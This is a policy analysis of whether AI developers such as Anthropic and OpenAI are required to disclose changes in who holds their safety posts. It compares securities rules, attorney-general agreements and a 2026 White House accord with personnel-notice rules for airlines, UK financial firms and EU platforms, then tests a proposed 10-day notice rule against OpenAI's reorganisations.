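Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives more detail about who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body with safety duties, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to have expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. A separate company set up by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

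Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the October version of the prospectus showed Anthropic playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. In this reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. This is a critic's view, and companies may not be candid in a prospectus about their willingness to lose money. But it bears on how much the trust could do if the founders left a safety post empty.

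Both known holders of the post, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, are co-founders, so they belong to the group that controls those votes. An officer with that much standing is hard to sideline, which helps because he may need to stop a release. But he also shares control of the company whose releases he approves.

Companies going public usually warn investors that they depend on a few key people. At Anthropic, the trust would also take control of the company once enough founders had left, according to Mowshowitz. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) treated this succession plan as unusual among public companies. Investors therefore have much more reason to care if Kaplan leaves Anthropic than if he stays as chief science officer and passes the safety post to a colleague.

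The 8-K rule makes the same distinction. Suppose Kaplan is a named executive officer because of his pay. If he left the company, Anthropic would have to report it within four business days. It would not have to report him giving up only the safety post, because he would still be chief science officer. SEC staff treat an officer as having left a position if the company removes so many duties that the officer no longer does that job, but losing a part-time role would not normally remove that many.

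His successor's appointment would not need a report either, unless the successor was also joining the board or taking one of the listed offices. The Responsible Scaling Officer is arguably an executive officer by virtue of that role alone, since it involves proposing changes to the policy and approving release decisions. Even if the SEC agreed, the officer's departure would trigger a report only if the officer was also among the few best-paid executives.

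The rule does not cover the trustees either, because a trustee is neither a director nor an officer of Anthropic. Anthropic was still private when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026, but the rule would not apply to such a departure now. It does cover the directors whom the trust elects.

A stock-market listing makes it riskier for a company to leave out some facts. US securities law doesn't generally punish a company for saying nothing, and the Supreme Court confirmed in Macquarie v. Moab (2024) that a pure omission is not enough for a claim under the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can be. If Anthropic told investors that a Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed its releases while the post was empty, shareholders might have a case. They would need to show that the fact mattered to investors and that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Buyers of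 the shares do not have to prove intent for statements in the registration statement itself.

### OpenAI's plans, and companies already listed

OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by July 2026. In June, Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to list before the end of the year. No public registration statement from OpenAI is known as of early December. A company that files confidentially must publish its statement at least 15 days before marketing its shares to investors, so an OpenAI listing this year looks unlikely.

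When OpenAI publishes an S-1, it will have to list its directors and executive officers. The clause on significant employees will also apply, because OpenAI does not yet file regular reports. The company could use that clause to name Dylan Scandinaro, the Head of Preparedness, or Jain, or it could decide that neither meets the test.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been subject to these rules for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them when it went public in June 2026. A further obstacle at Alphabet and SpaceX is that their AI developers are parts of a larger group. SEC guidance (2017) applies most 8-K events to subsidiaries as well as the parent, but not changes of directors and principal officers. For example, Lila Ibrahim was chief operating officer of Google DeepMind in April 2025 and co-chaired one of its safety councils, but the SEC's list covers only the chief operating officer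 of Alphabet.

| Company | Safety post in its published documents | Would a departure require a Form 8-K? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not if the person keeps another executive title |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Leaders of the safety councils | No, unless they are also directors or top officers of Alphabet |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Possibly for the first, depending on pay; very unlikely for the second |
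| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Only for an officer who is on the list or among the best paid; not for a delegate |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Risk owners | No, unless they are also directors or top officers of SpaceX |

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is a manager, not a board member. Microsoft may be the most likely of the five to file a report about someone with a safety duty, because it gives executive officers the final decision. But the form would report only that an executive had left, and a reader would need Microsoft's framework to see that a safety duty had passed to someone else.

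### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised so that a public benefit corporation runs the business under the control of the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, both with conditions attached.

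The agreements with authorities deal extensively with the Safety and Security Committee. It remains a committee of the Foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release. This is more power than the Preparedness Framework gives it.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and must not sit on the corporation's, but can attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as its directors. California's memorandum names Zico Kolter as the chair, while no safety framework names the holder of any comparable post. OpenAI would break the conditions on the chair if it replaced him with someone from the corporation's board, regardless of what it announced.

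Separating the boards makes the chair of the committee that can stop a release more independent of the business. But if the corporation is the entity that lists its shares, as seems likely, the chair will be neither a director nor an officer of the listed company. OpenAI would then have to tell investors within four days if its chief accounting officer resigned, but not if the committee's chair left.

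Under Delaware's terms, OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance. Abolishing the committee, or removing its power to halt a release, would clearly count. It is less clear whether appointing a new chair would. OpenAI could argue that governance means the structure and not the people in it. The attorney general's office could answer that the chair's role is so central to the conditions that a change of person is significant, particularly if the post will stay empty for a while. That argument has some force, but OpenAI's fits the wording better when a qualified successor takes over at once.

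The notice goes to the attorney general, and the terms do not require either side to publish it. No such notice is publicly known. A member of the public could file a records request in either state, though exemptions for investigations and confidential business information might block it. It is unknown whether OpenAI notified either office before Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026.

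Staff roles get no comparable protection. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation changed who runs its safety teams but left the committee and its powers in place, so it was probably not the kind of corporate governance change Delaware meant.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

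*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved.

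The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on X on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to do the following:

| Due by | What the company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
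| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The leader of each internal team will hold a safety post as defined here, so the accord could create or redefine several such posts within weeks. None of the commitments requires a company to name that leader or report a change of leader. The roadmap is the only item that a company has promised to announce. It would be a natural place to name the leader, but a company could keep its promise by publishing only a list of technical milestones.

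The wording also lets companies name a team they already have. OpenAI could designate the staff under Jain, for example, and outsiders might not learn whether anyone's duties had changed. An external auditor could notice that the team had no leader. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, and the listed commitments do not include publishing their findings.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted in the text that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

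Securities law gives the promises slightly more weight for every signatory except OpenAI, because the others are listed or belong to a listed group. If one of these companies falsely told investors in its next annual report that it had formed the team, it could face a lawsuit.

Outsiders will find the board committee the easiest part of the accord to track. At those five signatories, the committee's members will be directors, so the parent company must report within four business days if one of them leaves the board. A director who leaves only the committee can still do so without a public report. Anthropic may have to go further than Nasdaq requires, because it is controlled by a single shareholder or group, and Nasdaq exempts such companies from having a majority of independent directors.

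## What a rule written for personnel changes contains

Airlines, financial firms, large online platforms and many organisations that handle personal data must tell a regulator who holds certain posts. A US airline has 10 days to report that its director of safety has left, whether or not it has found a replacement. A UK financial firm has 10 business days to report that a senior manager has left a post, and the public can look up its approved senior managers. EU rules on online platforms and data protection officers set no deadline. Under a 10-day rule for AI developers, a regulator would have learned of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move at OpenAI about 11 days before he announced it on LinkedIn. But a rule copied from the airline rule would have covered only part of OpenAI's July 2026 merger of research and safety.

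### US airlines

The airline rule, section 119.65 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*), applies to most airlines that fly large aircraft on scheduled routes. Each airline must have qualified people working full-time as director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot for each category of aircraft, director of maintenance and chief inspector, or in equivalent posts.

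The airline's manual must describe the duties and authority of each post and list the holders' names and business addresses. The airline must also notify its supervising office at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days of "any change in personnel or any vacancy" in these posts. The rule does not require anyone to tell the public.

The regulation itself lists the post of director of safety, so an airline cannot remove it by rewriting its manual. The airline can ask the FAA to approve fewer or different posts, but it must show that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety, given its aircraft and the kind of flying it does. Under FAA guidance, an airline with a vacancy that is hard to fill can also ask permission to appoint an employee who falls short of the usual requirements, though not one who lacks the necessary licences.

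### UK financial firms

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a person needs a regulator's approval before taking on certain functions at a financial firm, such as chief executive or head of compliance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives a firm ten business days to report that a senior manager has permanently stopped performing a function. This covers resignations, dismissals and moves to another job within the same firm, which is how OpenAI's first two Heads of Preparedness left the post.

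If a senior manager is away for more than 12 weeks, the firm has seven business days to report the absence. The FCA wants to hear of dismissals within one business day where possible. A firm can't avoid these duties by signing a confidentiality agreement with the person who is leaving.

The regime is less strict about who does the job in the meantime. Someone without approval can fill in for up to 12 weeks, and since April 2026 they can stay longer if the firm applies for their approval within that time, according to *Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026), a law firm's client note. The firm does not have to report that it is using this rule. The same reforms let many firms send the regulator revised statements of a senior manager's responsibilities once every six months, rather than promptly after each significant change. They must still keep their internal copies up to date.

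The public part of the system is the Financial Services Register. *Part XXIII Public Record, Disclosure of Information and Co-operation* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the FCA to keep a record, that anyone can inspect, of each approved person's name, their firm and whether they are a senior manager. The register also includes people approved in the past, and software can access it for free, so a tracker could check for changes automatically. For some directors and less senior staff, it shows when their roles started and ended, according to the FCA's *User guide*. But the statute sets no deadline for updating an entry, so the public may learn of a change later than the regulator.

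### EU online platforms and data protection officers

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the Council of the EU's text, each provider must have a head of compliance who is an independent senior manager and reports directly to its management body. The provider must give this person's name and contact details to the European Commission and a national regulator. The article sets no deadline and does not mention vacancies, but its most natural reading is that providers must also name each new head.

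Article 41 also forbids a company from removing its head of compliance without the management body's prior approval. Under a similar rule for AI, the chief executive of Larkspur, the invented developer, would need the board's approval before dismissing its risk officer, Ines. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all run services large enough to fall under Article 41, so they already have to give regulators the name of their head of compliance.

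Data protection officers check how an organisation handles personal data. Under Article 37(7) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation with such an officer must publish the officer's contact details and send them to its regulator. The article does not mention the officer's name, but the regulator in Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, asks for it. The Irish regulator is the Data Protection Commission, and its *Data Protection Officer Register* (2026) states that organisations must report changes to the officer's details and that the register is not public. An organisation removing its officer from the register must explain why.

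The commission considers that publishing the officer's name may be good practice but is not necessary. An organisation can publish a dedicated email address instead, so the officer could change without the people who write to that address noticing.

| Rule | Posts covered | Name required? | Deadline for a change | Who learns of it | Do vacancies count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines, 14 CFR 119.65 | Director of safety and four others | Yes, in the airline's manual | 10 days | The FAA | Yes |
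| UK Senior Managers Regime | Senior functions that need approval | Yes | Ten business days after a departure; approval before most appointments | The regulator, then the public through the register | The departure counts; temporary cover may go unreported |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Head of compliance | Yes | None | The Commission and a national regulator | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 37(7) | Data protection officer | Not in the article; Ireland's regulator asks for it | None | The regulator; the public gets contact details | Not mentioned |

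### Proposals for AI developers

Some proposals for AI developers contain parts of such a rule. New York's original RAISE Act would have made developers put senior people in charge of compliance, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish an executive risk officer. Each would have created a post or required someone to fill it, but none would have made the developer report when the person in that post changed.

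New York's amended law is closer to a notice rule because it requires three registered contacts, but these contacts need not hold safety posts. SB 53 and the EU code cover changes to a framework but not changes in who carries it out.

### The case for a duty

One reason to require disclosure is accountability. OpenAI did not say who decided in August 2026 to slow work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A list of role-holders would not have proved who made the decision, but it would have shown a regulator whom to ask.

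A duty to report vacancies would also reveal empty posts, which outsiders now have to infer from indirect signs. The company would have to state in writing whether it had left the post empty, abolished it or given its work to someone else.

The third benefit is that companies would be on an equal footing. Anthropic announced Jared Kaplan's appointment as Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI said nothing publicly when it moved Aleksander Mądry. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that announces a departure invites awkward questions that it might have avoided by keeping quiet, which gives candid companies a reason to disclose less. If every company had to file the same notice, filing one would no longer draw attention.

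Complying would take little work, because a developer already knows who holds its posts. The earlier table lists twelve changes at OpenAI between May 2024 and October 2026, about five a year, and several may not have involved a safety post. Even counting changes that never became public, OpenAI would probably have had to send only a handful of short forms each year.

### Objections and replies

Harassment is the best reason to be careful about a public list. Someone who approves a dangerous model, or blocks a popular one, could receive threats from strangers. The UK publishes the names of senior managers at banks, but a bank's head of compliance probably attracts less anger than the person who decides whether to release a frontier model. A rule could reduce the danger, though not eliminate it, by publishing only a name, title and dates, leaving out junior committee members, and allowing exemptions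 for people who face credible threats.

A list of a few top posts would do little to help rivals recruit a company's staff, though companies might also raise this complaint. Developers already know each other's senior safety staff from research papers, conferences and former colleagues. OpenAI found Dylan Scandinaro, whom it hired from Anthropic to be its Head of Preparedness, without a register. Competition for these people is real, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* took his hiring as a sign of "escalating competition for talent". A list would be more useful to recruiters if it included every member of an internal review committee, which is another reason to leave those names out of the public version.

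The security objection is that spies and criminals might target the people on the list. A person who can approve a release may have access to unpublished test results or details of a model's safeguards, and a newly appointed officer might be easier to deceive with a fake message from a colleague. The objection is strongest for staff who protect model weights, and a rule could leave their names out. Listing one more duty adds little risk for a chief science officer whose name and photograph are already on the company's website.

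Ordinary turnover could look like a warning in a public register. OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so a register might show several people leaving at once simply because their terms had ended, and some journalists would probably misread this. Giving the type of change, such as the end of a term, would help. A few years of complete records would also help by showing readers how much turnover is normal. Without those records, the public mainly hears about dramatic departures, which are poor evidence of the normal rate.

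The hardest objection to answer is that a company could name a figurehead, giving the title of safety officer to someone without much power while the chief executive or head of product made the decisions. The public would then have the wrong name. This has some precedent in UK finance. According to *Phase 1 SMCR Changes*, the FCA believed that firms had sometimes given one category of senior manager role to people who were too junior. In April 2026, the FCA clarified that the role should go only to the top layer of executive management.

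This kind of arrangement could be easier to spot if a notice had to include the holder's duties, the person they report to, and anyone who can overrule them. OpenAI, for example, would have to disclose that its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a designee decides. A company could still describe the post inaccurately, but making a false statement to a regulator is riskier than leaving a vague impression on its website.

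### Notice to a regulator alone

Developers could avoid most of the problems of publicity by notifying only a regulator, as airlines do. The regulator would know about a vacancy and could ask how the company was handling it. Strangers and recruiters would not get a list of names, although the regulator would have to protect its copy from hackers.

This works for airlines partly because the FAA supervises them closely and the law requires them to fill the posts. An AI regulator with few staff might receive a notice and do nothing, and outsiders would not know about the notice. If the law did not require a safety officer, a developer could report the post as vacant and leave it vacant. A notice rule for AI would therefore be much weaker without a list of required duties and an official whose job includes following up.

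A better compromise would be to give the names to the regulator and publish the status of each post. The public entry for Larkspur might read "Model Risk Officer: vacant since 1 March" or "filled, holder changed on 1 March". Outsiders could then detect vacancies and check whether policy changed after a new officer took over. They could not judge whether the new officer was qualified or independent, so there is still a good case for publishing the names of the few people who can approve or stop a release.

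The easiest route to such a system may be New York's power to add items to developers' disclosure statements.

### Testing a 10-day rule on Candela's move

Candela stopped being Head of Preparedness on about 24 March 2025, according to the best estimate, which counts back from his LinkedIn post of 14 April. Under a 10-day rule, OpenAI would have had to notify a regulator by 3 April, 11 days before he posted. Under the UK's limit of ten business days, the deadline would have been 7 April, a week before he posted.

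The start date is uncertain by a few days, so the 10-day deadline would fall between 31 March and 6 April. The bigger uncertainty is whether he had already handed over the work. If he stopped running preparedness at the end of December 2024, as one reading of a later interview suggests, the deadline would have been 10 January, 94 days before his post. The rule would therefore have to define when a gradual handover counts as a change. A sensible definition would be the day someone gives up the title or the main duties, whichever comes first.

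The notice would have been valuable even if it hadn't told the public about the move any sooner. An airline has to report a vacancy as well as a departure, so under the same rule OpenAI would have had to state in early April 2025 whether the post was empty. If it wanted to divide the work among several teams, as it told a reporter it had, it would have needed the regulator's approval to operate without the post. These filings would have left a dated record of what happened to the job during the ten months before Scandinaro's appointment.

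All this assumes the rule covered the Head of Preparedness. A rule limited to posts named in a developer's own framework might have missed the change, because neither of the frameworks OpenAI used that spring required the post. The list of duties has to be in the law or in a document the regulator approves, because otherwise a developer can remove a post from the rule by editing its framework.

### Testing it on the merger of July 2026

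If a 10-day rule with the airlines' wording had covered OpenAI's head of safety systems in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to report that Johannes Heidecke no longer held the post and that Saachi Jain was filling it as interim head. The news had leaked by 10 July, so the notice would not have come much sooner than the press reports. But it could have settled whether the post still existed, which Engadget and The Next Web disagreed about.

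But the airlines' wording would not have required OpenAI to report the merger. The wording covers changes of people and vacancies in listed posts, and Mia Glaese's post was new. OpenAI could have accurately disclosed Jain's appointment without mentioning that safety teams now reported to an executive who also led research.

The UK rules would have done better in one respect. If Glaese's post counted as a senior management function, the regulator would have known about her appointment before she started, because she would have needed approval. Jain could have filled in for up to 12 weeks without approval. But if existing managers' responsibilities changed, the regulator might not have received a revised statement until January 2027, because the reporting period is six months.

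Wording that follows duties instead of titles would catch the merger. The law would first list the duties that matter: testing models for dangerous capabilities, judging whether safeguards are adequate, approving or stopping a release, and reporting to the board on these subjects. A developer would then have to notify the regulator within 10 days if:

- a different person takes on a listed duty, even temporarily
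- nobody holds a listed duty
- a listed duty moves to another post, or the developer divides it or merges it with other work
- the person who holds a listed duty gets a new manager, or takes charge of research or product development

Of these conditions, the merger most clearly meets the last. The Next Web counted it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, and this wording would have required a dated notice each time. Companies reorganise often, so the condition should cover only the role-holder's direct manager. Otherwise a developer would have to file a notice whenever someone several levels higher changed jobs.

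The same wording would have helped in the August 2026 dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team. TNW described the division of the team's work by subject as undisputed, and the wording would have required a notice of that change whether or not OpenAI still had something it called a Preparedness team. If the division took effect on 31 July, the notice would have been due by 10 August, about six days before the news broke.

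| Change at OpenAI in 2026 | Airline wording | Wording that follows duties |
|---|---|---|
| Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head of safety systems | Notice, if the law lists the post | Notice |
| Safety teams began reporting to Glaese, who also leads research | No notice | Notice |
| OpenAI divided preparedness work by subject | Notice only if the Head of Preparedness changed or the post fell vacant | Notice |

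Neither version would require OpenAI to disclose an informal shift of power, such as Jain keeping every duty on paper while Glaese made the decisions. Someone would have to interview staff and read records of past decisions to find that out. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this.
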